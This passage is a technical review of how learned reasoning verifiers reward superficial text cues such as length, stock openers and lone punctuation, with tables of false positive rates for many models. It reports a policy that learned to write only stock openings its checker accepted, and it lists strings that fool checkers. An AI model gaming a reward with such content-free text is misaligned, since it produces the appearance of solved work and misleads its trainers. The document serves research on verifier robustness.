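# Superficial textual cues in learned reasoning verifiers

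## What reasoning verifiers do and how a superficial cue is detected

A reasoning verifier is a model trained to judge whether a solution, one of its steps, or its final answer is correct. Developers usually build one by further training an existing language model on solutions labeled correct or incorrect. Most published work concerns mathematics, where answers are easy to check and language models still reach wrong answers through an error in a long derivation, or right answers through invalid reasoning.

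A verifier's score should depend only on the reasoning, but it can also depend on superficial cues, which are features of the text that can change without affecting whether the reasoning is valid. Examples include length, layout, a confident tone and a stock opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". If a feature tended to accompany correct solutions in the training data, the verifier may have learned to reward the feature itself. This learned reliance is called a shortcut. It does little harm while the feature and correctness are correlated, but it causes errors when they no longer are, for instance when a model adopts the favoured style without solving the problem.

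### Step verifiers

A step verifier, which most papers call a process reward model (PRM), scores each step of a solution, usually between 0 and 1. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained an influential early example at OpenAI, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). After the last token of each step (a token is a word or part of one), their model predicts whether that step is correct, so it scores every step in one pass over the text.

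The score comes from two numbers. By the end of a given step the model has processed the question and everything written so far. It then assigns a logit, a raw score that can take any value, to a token meaning "correct" (often a plus sign) and another to a token meaning "incorrect" (a minus sign). Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CoLD*, convert the pair into a score with a softmax:

r = exp(l+) / (exp(l+) + exp(l−))

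Here l+ is the logit for "correct" and l− the logit for "incorrect". The score depends only on the difference between them. Equal logits give 0.50, a lead of 2 for "correct" gives 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different design, in which a small added network produces the two logits at a special marker after each step, before the same softmax is applied. In both designs, any property of the text that raises l+ relative to l− raises the score, and both sound inferences and extra words can do this.

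*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two things a step verifier's score can measure: whether the current step is correct, and how likely a solution continued from that step is to reach the right final answer. After a wrong step in an easy problem, that likelihood may still be high, because the model writing the rest often recovers. What the score measures depends on the labels used to train the verifier. Labels from human graders who mark each step, as in the PRM800K dataset, train it to judge correctness, while labels produced automatically by sampling continuations, as in Math-Shepherd, push it towards estimating the chance of reaching the right answer.

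Lightman and colleagues labelled solutions only up to the first incorrect step. Gadetsky and colleagues do the same because the correctness of a step becomes ambiguous once an earlier one is wrong. A verifier trained this way still scores the steps after the first mistake, but its training data had no labels for them.

### Combining the step scores

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to reduce each solution's step scores to one number. Three common rules are the minimum (the lowest step score), the last-step rule (the final step's score), and the product of all the scores. *VersaPRM* (2025) also considers the average. Lightman and colleagues chose the product because it has the clearest interpretation. If each score is the probability that its step is correct, the product represents the probability that every step is correct.

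Suppose a verifier scores the three steps of a solution 0.98, 0.41 and 0.95. Someone then rewrites the second step in more words without changing the mathematics, and its score rises to 0.70 while the other two scores stay the same.

| Rule | Original solution | Wordier second step |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.38 | 0.65 |

A rival solution with a minimum step score of 0.60 would beat the original solution but lose to the rewritten one, even though the rewriting did not change the logic. Under the last-step rule, the rewriting has no effect in this example. It could have one in practice, because the verifier scores the final step with all the earlier text as input, including the padded step.

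The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. Zhang and colleagues argue that multiplying them makes sense when each score is the probability that one step is correct, but not when each score predicts whether the final answer will be correct, because those predictions overlap and the last one already draws on the whole solution. Their best-of-8 comparisons supported this. The last-step rule worked better for verifiers trained on sampled continuations, while the minimum and product worked better for those trained on step judgements from people or a language model.

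Papers from 2026 still differ in how they turn step scores into a single score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the final step's score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product of the step scores for verifiers trained as yes-or-no classifiers and the minimum for those that output an unrestricted number.

The choice also determines where a superficial cue can change the overall score. Under the minimum, a phrase that raises the score of any step other than the weakest has no effect. Under the product, every step affects the result, and so does the number of steps. Five steps at 0.98 multiply to 0.90, but twenty multiply to only 0.67. Splitting one argument into more lines can therefore lower its score even if the verifier has learned no preference about layout.

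### Answer checkers

The second kind of verifier ignores the individual steps. An answer checker is a language model that receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and returns a verdict on whether the response is correct. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write this as a function:

J(question, reference, response) → YES or NO

A simple program can do the same job when answers have a fixed form, but it struggles when a correct answer can take many forms, such as a sentence of explanation or an unexpectedly rearranged expression. In a comparison by Zhao and colleagues on VerifyBench, a public test of reference-based grading, the rule-based checker math-verify reached 67% accuracy, while the language model GPT-4o reached 94%. Language models are used here because they can handle varied answers, but this flexibility also means that wording can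 affect their verdicts.

A superficial cue can still mislead a checker that has the reference answer in its prompt. The checker only has to compare two answers, not solve the problem, but its output is still a prediction from text, and the set-up does not guarantee that the model makes the comparison.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a verifier is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N solutions to a problem, the verifier scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions per problem, and selecting with their step verifier solved 78.2% of the problems in a representative subset of MATH, a collection of competition problems. More recent experiments tend to draw smaller samples. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, for example, reports averages over N from 8 to 128.

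Best-of-N selection is also the standard test of a verifier, but it is a weak way to detect reliance on superficial cues. It grades the chosen solution by its final answer, so a verifier gets full credit even if that solution reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. A verifier can therefore score well while missing many reasoning errors. Zhang and colleagues examined this with ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which annotators marked the first wrong step. Among solutions with a correct answer but a faulty derivation, their own two released verifiers located the error in 54% and 58% of cases on average across four problem sets, and the best of the other step verifiers located it in 38%.

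Guided search applies the scores earlier, while a solution is still being written. In beam search, the most common version, the system holds several partial solutions, extends each by one step in a few different ways, scores the extensions and keeps only the best ones. A superficial cue can affect which extensions are kept in every round, and the search does not return to a sound line of reasoning once it has dropped it.

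In reinforcement learning, the verifier's output becomes a reward. Training adjusts the model that writes the solutions, called the policy, so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. With an answer checker, the reward is usually 1 for YES and 0 for NO. The other two uses, selection and search, can only choose among texts that the policy already produces, whereas training changes what it produces. If padding raises the reward, training will make padding more common. Lightman and colleagues noted in 2023 that a system built on a reward model "is only as reliable as the reward model itself", referring to both search and reinforcement learning.

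### Why a correlation is not enough

A correlation between a cue and the score is not enough to show that a verifier uses the cue as a shortcut, because the cue may also correlate with correctness. For example, one could plot the number of words in each step against its score, but length may itself be related to correctness. Zheng and colleagues note that a step of only one or two words has little room to state a piece of mathematics clearly, so it is less likely to be right.

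A correlation between step length and verifier score does not show that the verifier relies on length. Suppose 80% of the long steps in a test set are correct, but only 50% of the short ones. A verifier that gives 1 to every correct step and 0 to every wrong one, based only on the logic, will average 0.80 on the long steps and 0.50 on the short ones, so its scores will correlate with length. The absence of a correlation is also inconclusive. If wrong steps in a test set tend to be longer than correct ones, a real preference for length could raise their scores enough to cancel out the correlation that correctness alone would produce.

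Comparing correct steps only with other correct steps, and wrong steps only with other wrong steps, removes part of the problem, but other differences remain. Longer correct steps may come from harder questions or from a different model that uses different phrasing, and the verifier may be responding to those differences rather than to length.

### The score-change test

A better approach takes one solution, alters it, and scores both versions. The solution serves as its own comparison, so the difficulty of the question and the style of the original writer drop out. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, measure the change in the score of the whole solution:

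ΔR = R(edited solution) − R(original solution)

ΔR should be near zero for a validity-preserving edit, which changes wording or arrangement but not correctness. One example changes "Compute the sum of the first three terms: 2+4+6=12" to "Add the initial three numbers together to get 2 + 4 + 6 = 12." ΔR should be strongly negative for an edit that breaks the logic. In another example, the original question has Jeff walking to a workplace 3 miles away and back five times a week. The edited question changes the distance to 8 miles and the trips to seven a week, but the solution still uses the old numbers. Each sentence of the solution reads as smoothly as before, but it no longer answers the question.

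A verifier has to keep its score steady when a text is harmlessly reworded and lower it when the logic is broken. One that gave every text 0.90 would pass the first test with a ΔR of zero, but fail the second because ΔR would still be zero. A verifier that marked down anything unusual would do well on broken logic but fail on harmless paraphrase.

Zheng and colleagues define length bias by the same comparison, but only for edits that change length without changing meaning or correctness. They subtract in the opposite order, original minus altered, so a preference for longer text gives a negative number when the altered version is longer.

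Faulty edits can distort the result. Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o write the edits and then check that the mathematics was unchanged, and they inspected by hand the pairs whose score moved by more than 0.5. This helps, but faulty edits may remain among the pairs with smaller changes, which got less scrutiny. The limits of the score range can also hide an effect. A step that starts at 0.98 can gain at most 0.02 from padding, however strong the verifier's bias toward length, and a solution that starts at 0.20 can fall by at most 0.20 when its logic breaks. An average change near zero is therefore weaker evidence of stability when the solutions already scored well.

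Tiwari and colleagues score a whole solution by its last step's score for the Skywork verifiers, which estimate the chance of success, and by the minimum step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is meant to locate the first error. With the minimum, a rewording that raised every step's score except the lowest would leave the solution's score unchanged. Step-by-step measurements can therefore reveal a bias that whole-solution measurements miss.

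A clean positive ΔR can establish that the verifier reacts to form, but it leaves unclear which feature causes the reaction, because a rephrased step is often also a little longer and more formal.

### The false positive rate for content-free responses

Answer checkers allow a simpler test that needs no edited solutions. The tester submits a content-free response, which makes no attempt at an answer, and counts how often the checker returns YES. Zhao and colleagues used ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. The false positive rate is the share of wrong or empty responses that the checker accepts as correct. For example, if the checker accepts a lone colon as the answer to 45 of 1,000 questions, the rate for that response is 4.5%.

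With this measure, the right verdict is not in dispute. A colon answers none of the questions, so every YES is an error that no reasoning in the response could have caused. However, a checker can score perfectly by rejecting everything, so a low false positive rate is useful only if the checker can also recognise a correct answer. Among the Qwen2.5 models that Zhao and colleagues tested, the smallest, with half a billion parameters, had the lowest false positive rate. Its agreement with human graders on ordinary responses, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), was only 0.10, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 for the larger models.

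## How superficial cues enter a verifier through its training data

A superficial cue can become associated with the label "correct" in two ways. Correct steps may carry the cue more often than incorrect ones, even when the labels are accurate. Alternatively, incorrect steps may be mislabelled as correct more often when they carry the cue. Random label errors matter less, because they make the scores noisier without favouring any one feature. The source of the labels therefore has a large effect on which cues a verifier learns.

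### Human labels

Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K dataset contains about 800,000 human labels on steps from 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They knew the right final answer but had no reference solution. To join the main phase, a labeller had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Labellers who met that threshold could still make mistakes, and they may have accepted fluent wrong steps more readily than clumsily worded ones, though this is a conjecture.

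The choice of solutions to label can also affect which cues the verifier learns. One model, fine-tuned to put each step on a new line, wrote all of them, so the labels cover a narrow range of styles. In the main phase, the researchers mostly chose "convincing" solutions, meaning those that the current verifier scored highly despite a wrong final answer, and they retrained the verifier between rounds. This should partly counteract shortcuts. If the verifier overvalues a phrase, wrong solutions containing it are more likely to be selected, and labellers then mark the errors in them. But labelling stopped at the first error, so a solution that goes wrong at step 8 adds one negative label and seven labels for acceptable steps in the same style.

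PRM800K is still in use. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, trains by default on a random fifth of it.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with an automatic procedure. A language model called the completer starts from a given step and writes N continuations, each ending in a final answer. The step's hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. Its soft label is the fraction of continuations that do.

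Either kind of label can therefore be wrong about the step itself. Suppose a step is wrong, but the completer repairs the mistake in 20% of its continuations. With N continuations, the chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 is 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for four continuations and 83% for eight. The opposite error occurs on difficult problems. If the completer succeeds only 10% of the time after a correct step, the chance that all eight continuations fail and the step gets a 0 is 0.9^8, or 43%.

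Wang and colleagues labeled 160 steps by hand from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With four continuations per step, hard labels agreed with the hand labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell as the number of continuations rose further, which they attributed to false positives. Hard labels are much less accurate on harder mathematics. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels from seven completers with the human labels in PRM800K and found only 61% to 67% agreement. Larger completers did no better, perhaps because stronger models also correct more wrong steps. Agreement rose to between 67% and 71% when a second language model removed continuations that had reached the right answer by correcting the step being labeled.

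In one of their examples, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. A verifier trained on the unfiltered labels scores that step 0.89, and one trained on the filtered labels scores it 0.43.

Xie and colleagues then used the verifier to revise its own training labels, replacing a label with the verifier's score wherever the two differed greatly. This raised the verifier's average F1 on ProcessBench from 44.3 to 57.4. F1 here combines the share of first errors located with the share of correct solutions accepted. But if the verifier has already learned to rely on a superficial cue, its scores will differ from the labels that contradict that cue, and the procedure may replace those labels.

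Errors in continuation-based labels also depend on question difficulty. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the first error implied by the continuations with the one human annotators had marked. The automatic labels placed the error too early mainly on questions the completer seldom solved. With a strong completer, they placed it too late mainly on questions it usually solved. Wrong steps in easy problems are therefore especially likely to be labeled correct. A verifier trained on these labels could learn to associate correctness with familiar wording and small numbers, which are typical of easy problems. The published agreement figures average over all steps, so they cannot confirm this.

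Researchers disagree about how to treat steps from which only one or two continuations succeed. Zhang and colleagues required more successes out of eight before calling a step correct, and their verifiers got worse as the requirement rose. But *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that steps labelled correct after very few successes behave like mislabelled steps. Both findings can hold, because a stricter rule labels all such steps incorrect, including correct steps in hard problems. Leaving these steps out of training avoids mislabelling them either way.

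### Verdicts of a larger model

A developer can also ask a larger language model to judge each step directly, as Zhang and colleagues did with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. On ProcessBench, this model accepts more than 90% of correct solutions in every problem set, but it locates the first error in only 63% of faulty solutions from GSM8K and 37% of those from Omni-MATH, which has olympiad-level problems. Its labels are therefore least reliable on wrong steps in hard problems.

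Labels from a judge are the most direct way for a superficial cue to enter a verifier. If the judge rates fluent or confident text more highly, its labels carry that bias, and the verifier learns to treat fluency or confidence as part of correctness. This is a real concern because some language models used as answer checkers accept responses that contain no answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers from the same starting model on each kind of label:

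| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (their own data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Larger model (same solutions) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Training on human labels gave the best error detection with the least data. The verifiers perform almost equally well in best-of-8 selection, so a developer who relied on that test alone would have little reason to prefer human labels.

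Zhang and colleagues also trained a verifier on only the solutions for which the continuations and the larger model agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data remained, and the verifier roughly matched the one trained on the larger model's verdicts for all 860,000 solutions. This filter removes labeling mistakes that only one source makes, but both could still miss a wrong step that reads well and is easy to repair.

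### How a correlation becomes a score

Even perfect labels can teach a shortcut. Take an invented training set of 1,000 steps, of which 850 are correct. A certain phrase occurs in 70% of the correct steps (595) and 30% of the incorrect ones (45). A model that can detect only this phrase minimises its training error by giving each group of steps its actual share of correct ones:

with the phrase: 595 / (595 + 45) = 0.93

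without the phrase: 255 / (255 + 105) = 0.71

These scores are useful on similar data. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect step, the correct step scores higher 49% of the time, the incorrect step scores higher 9% of the time, and the two tie otherwise.

Now suppose the model scores text by a different writer, who uses the phrase in half of all steps, whether or not they are correct. If 85% of the steps are still correct, the right score is 0.85 with or without the phrase, but the model still gives 0.93 with it and 0.71 without it. Correct and incorrect steps both average 0.82. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect step, each scores higher 25% of the time, and they tie the other 50%.

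A real verifier also has evidence about the reasoning. If it could check every step perfectly, the phrase would add nothing, so a cue should matter most where the mathematics is hard to check. Suppose the verifier detects a sign of error that is five times as common in incorrect steps as in correct ones, whether or not the phrase is present. This divides the odds of correctness by five, leaving a score of 0.73 with the phrase and 0.33 without it. With a cut-off of 0.5, the verifier accepts the step only if it contains the phrase.

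### Label imbalance and the PRISM method

The high share of correct steps in this example is realistic. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are. A wrong solution usually contains several correct steps before its first error.

PRM800K probably contains even fewer plainly wrong steps than its 73.1% share of positive labels suggests. About 95% of the labels came from the main phase, which had roughly ten labels per solution and allowed at most one of them to be negative. Negative labels can therefore make up at most about 11% of the dataset, so most of the non-positive labels must be neutral.

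Agrawal and colleagues argue that this imbalance makes verifiers give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, which they call overcredit bias. They illustrate it with results from *PRMBench* (2025), a test of step verifiers that also reports that they tend to favour positive scores. The false positive rates below follow from their accuracy figures.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps accepted (false positive rate) |
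|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% |

GenPRM-7B does not fit the pattern, since it rejects almost half of the correct steps. The other rates need careful interpretation because PRMBench penalises redundant steps as well as false ones, and a verifier trained to judge correctness may reasonably accept a true but redundant step.

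#### Why false positives might do more harm

Agrawal and colleagues claim that false positives do more damage than false negatives, and they prove a version of this for best-of-N selection. Their verifier only accepts or rejects, and the system picks one of the accepted solutions. Let p be the share of sampled solutions that are correct and α the false positive rate. If the verifier never rejects a correct solution, accuracy approaches this limit as N grows:

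p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.2 and α = 0.1, accuracy cannot exceed 71%, however many solutions the system samples. If instead the verifier has no false positives but rejects half of the correct solutions, accuracy is 62% with 8 samples and 97% with 32, and it approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

Each case sets the other error to zero, so the contrast is sharper than it would be in practice. Under the general formula in the paper's appendix, false negatives also lower the limit once there are any false positives. With α = 0.1, rejecting half of the correct solutions lowers the limit from 71% to 56%.

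A similar argument about reinforcement learning is that an inflated score can greatly increase the probability of a wrong step. In the formula used, though, the balance between a correct and an incorrect step depends on the difference between their scores, so scoring the correct step too low does as much damage to that balance as scoring the incorrect one too high by the same amount. The claimed asymmetry between the two errors therefore rests mainly on the best-of-N result.

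#### Training on comparisons

Their training method, PRISM (Precision Ranking for Improved Step Modeling), replaces separate judgements with comparisons. Each training example contains a correct and an incorrect next step after the same partial solution. The loss is

−log σ(r(correct) − r(incorrect))

where r is the verifier's score and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correct step's score rises above the other's, wherever the two scores lie. Standard training uses a pointwise loss, which pushes each score towards its own label.

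PRM800K yields about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues take a later step from the same solution and treat it as a wrong continuation at an earlier point. For example, writing down the root of a quadratic before simplifying the equation counts as wrong, even if the root is right. This brings the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. Training then moves from pairs with a wide score gap to pairs with a narrow one, and leaves out those in which the incorrect step already scores higher.

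PRISM cut the false positive rate of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised its false negative rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. A stricter cut-off would also reduce false positives and increase false negatives, but Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM gives a better trade-off across a range of cut-offs. The overall PRMBench score rose from 65.5 to 68.0.

The results on ProcessBench are less favourable. On its MATH problems, the retrained verifier found the first error more often (72.6%, up from 67.0%) but accepted fewer correct solutions (82.0%, down from 91.1%). Average F1 across the four problem sets fell from about 73.0 to 72.3, although the abstract claims an improvement.

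The downstream results are mostly positive. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of up to 33% in best-of-N selection and 22% in guided search. They also trained a small policy (1.5 billion parameters) with each verifier as the reward. The policy trained with PRISM scored 42.5% on GSM8K, against 31.2% with the original verifier, and 15.8% against 14.2% on MATH-500. It did slightly worse on two of the other four test sets, Minerva and Olympiad, where both policies scored below 7%.

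### Whether imbalance explains reliance on a cue

Imbalance between correct and incorrect steps can make a verifier's scores too high in general, but it does not explain why one phrase raises them more than another. Suppose the training set in the invented example had equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, with the phrase still in 70% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones. The score would fall from 0.93 to 0.70 for steps with the phrase and from 0.71 to 0.30 for steps without it, but the gap between the two scores on the logit scale would remain 1.69.

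Balancing the data would still lower the false positive rate. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model trained on imbalanced data accepts every step. The model trained on balanced data accepts only steps with the phrase, which include 30% of the incorrect steps in data like its training set. A verifier's false positive rate can therefore fall even when the verifier relies entirely on a cue.

The PRISM experiments also suggest that imbalance is only part of the explanation. Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned the verifier on 132,000 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect step, so the data were balanced. With the ordinary pointwise loss, its false positive rate fell only from 69.3% to 67.0%. The comparison loss accounted for most of the improvement. This does not rule out imbalance as a cause, because fine-tuning may be too weak to undo what the verifier learned in its original training. But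 Zhang and colleagues trained this verifier on continuation labels filtered by a larger model, not on PRM800K, so the imbalance measured in PRM800K cannot be the direct cause of its errors.

Training on comparisons does not by itself remove a shortcut either. If correct steps contain the phrase more often than the incorrect steps they are paired with, preferring the phrase still reduces the loss. With the example's rates and unrestricted scores, the best score gap for a model that detects only the phrase is again 1.69. PRISM's pair selection may even protect an existing shortcut, because it leaves out pairs in which a cue raises an incorrect step's score above the correct step's, and such pairs would most directly correct the mistake.

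Imbalance could still encourage shortcuts indirectly, because a verifier that sees few incorrect steps has less chance to learn what real errors look like and may rely more on easily detected features. Testing this would require training one verifier on balanced data and another on imbalanced data, then comparing how much rewording a solution changes each one's scores. PRISM's evaluations count accepted and rejected steps, so they don't measure this effect of rewording.

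### Responses with no attempt at an answer

These training sets also contain many failed attempts but few, if any, responses that make no attempt, and balancing the labels would not change that. Lightman and colleagues trained their generator on complete solutions that had reached the right answer. Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models trained on mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues took six to eight responses per problem from models built to answer such questions. A response consisting only of a colon would be rare in any of these collections, so training gives the verifier little guidance on how to score one.

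Step labels can teach a verifier to score steps highly even when they make no progress. Under the PRM800K instructions, labellers mark a step as neutral if it is reasonable and correct but doesn't advance the solution, and Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting neutral steps as positive. In an early phase of labelling, they found that some solutions got stuck in long runs of sensible neutral steps that made little progress. Continuation labels have a similar effect, since a stock opening line doesn't stop the completer from reaching the right answer.

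In an example from Xie and colleagues, a solution to a base-3 subtraction opens by announcing that it will proceed in steps, and their best verifier scores that line 0.943. Because the score depends only on the question and the text so far, a response that stopped there would also score 0.943 overall under the minimum, last-step or product rule. The full solution, which reaches the right answer, scores 0.891 under the minimum and 0.62 under the product, so both rules would rank the opening line alone above it. The line deserves a high step score because it contains no error, but the verifier's training labels record whether each step is acceptable and never penalize a response for stopping before it answers the question.

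## Answer checkers that accept punctuation and stock opening phrases

Many answer checkers accept responses with no content, even when the prompt includes the reference answer. Zhao and colleagues noticed this fault when a policy they were training stopped solving problems and wrote only stock openings, which its checker kept rewarding. They then measured how common the fault was among the checkers of 2025.

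### Acceptance rates across checkers and question sets

Zhao and colleagues paired their ten content-free responses with every question in five test sets. Three are mathematical: 1,319 word problems from GSM8K, 5,000 competition problems from MATH, and 933 harder problems from the AIME, an American competition. The other two are Multi-subject RLVR, with 6,000 questions from many fields, and a sample of 5,000 open-ended questions from NaturalReasoning. The general-purpose models were instructed to reply NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, so their prompt already covered content-free responses.

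The table gives false positive rates in percent, averaged over the ten responses. The last column gives the highest rate any single response reached on any one set.

| Checker | Multi-subject | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
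| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge (specialised) | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM (specialised) | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.5 |

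LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, accepted an empty response four times out of five. OpenAI's o1, which is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, did best among the general-purpose models, but it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as the answer to 37% of the GSM8K questions. The specialised checkers, trained to compare answers, mostly did better than the general-purpose models. But each used its own prompt, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompt. Two further checkers that Zhao and colleagues trained to reject such responses accepted them less than 1% of the time on average.

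A checker's error rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rate on another. GPT-4o and o1 made far more of these errors on GSM8K, the easiest mathematical set, than on AIME, the hardest. Claude 4 Sonnet made more on AIME (28.2%) than on GSM8K (4.7%).

Ordinary accuracy is no better a guide. On VerifyBench, the public test of reference-based grading, Qwen2.5-72B scored 94% and LLaMA3-70B 93%, while General-Verifier scored 68%. A developer choosing a checker by that test would prefer the two models that accept empty responses most often. VerifyBench measures how well a checker grades its own set of responses, so a checker with a high score can still fail on text that looks nothing like an answer.

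Checkers built on language models also tend to be lenient with ordinary wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. In one comparison they cite, on a subset of MATH, a language-model checker accepted 33.6% of incorrect responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no incorrect responses and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, is one exception to this leniency. It accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A general bias towards YES could partly explain why checkers accept empty responses, but not why they accept some and reject others.

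### Differences between the ten responses

The next table averages the published rates over the five question sets, rounded to whole percentages.

| Response | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet | General-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank space | 57 | 21 | 27 | 45 |
| Full stop | 66 | 6 | 9 | <1 |
| Comma | 62 | 1 | 4 | <1 |
| Colon | 69 | 10 | 25 | 4 |
| "Thought process:" | 79 | 19 | 13 | 45 |
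| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 78 | 35 | 23 | 2 |
| "Solution" in English | 82 | 30 | 16 | <1 |
| "Solution" in Chinese | 80 | 20 | 4 | <1 |
| "Solution" in Japanese | 41 | <1 | 3 | <1 |
| "Solution" in Spanish | 54 | 4 | 1 | <1 |

Qwen2.5-72B accepts almost anything, although it accepts openers more often than punctuation. GPT-4o is more selective. It accepts the Chinese word for "solution" on about 20% of questions and its Japanese equivalent on fewer than 1%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models accept such words because they look harmless and are common in question-and-answer data. That might explain the gap if the Chinese word is much more common than the Japanese one in GPT-4o's training text, but the composition of that text is not public.

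General-Verifier has a low average acceptance rate because it almost never accepts eight of the ten responses, though it accepts the other two nearly half the time. On AIME it accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0% of the problems and a comma for 0.1%. The average therefore depends heavily on which strings the testers included. Without those two, General-Verifier would have averaged about 1% and looked safe. When a checker supplies rewards, the worst case matters more than the average because a policy needs only one response that earns reward.

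*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) independently found the same problem when it tested mathematics checkers with empty symbols, random gibberish and false claims that the answer is correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, checkers that write out their judgement were fooled by these patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, whether or not developers had fine-tuned them for the task. Checkers trained only to classify a response were fooled much less often.

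Multi-sub RM is a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen2.5-72B accepts two-thirds of empty responses, but Multi-sub RM accepts only about 1%, compared with 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning. This is probably because the training responses were ordinary attempts at an answer, which Qwen2.5-72B grades well (its Cohen's kappa with human graders is 0.88). The training data therefore contained few bad verdicts on empty text for the smaller model to copy. Multi-sub RM's own prompt may also explain part of the improvement.

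### Model size

Larger checkers are not reliably safer. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The false-positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The pattern was similar on all five question sets.

The paper proposes a different explanation for each part of the curve. The smallest model may compare the response with the reference almost literally, so it outputs NO whenever they look different, even for many correct answers. Models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters may detect a loose similarity of meaning without being able to check it. At 7 and 14 billion, the model may be able to compare precisely while remaining conservative about outputting YES. The largest models may solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own answer instead of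 the response. Only this last hypothesis was tested, and only partially.

The LLaMA3 models do not follow this curve. The 8-billion model averages 76.9% and the 70-billion model 80.6%, so a roughly ninefold increase in size barely changes the rate. The difference between families is much larger. LLaMA3-8B accepts empty responses about six times as often as Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly the same size. Some aspect of training evidently matters more here than the number of parameters. Zhao and colleagues recommend mid-sized checkers as the best compromise between accuracy and robustness, but their evidence comes from one family.

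### Step-by-step judging and voting

A natural remedy is to let the checker reason before it decides. Zhao and colleagues rewrote the prompt to ask for a step-by-step comparison, sampled five judgements for each response and took the majority verdict. The table shows false positive rates before and after the change. The overall averages for the two LLaMA3 models are calculated from their published rates on each set.

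| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 54.0 → 38.1 | 66.8 → 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 12.6 → 40.4 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 89.1 → 57.4 | 80.6 → 69.4 |
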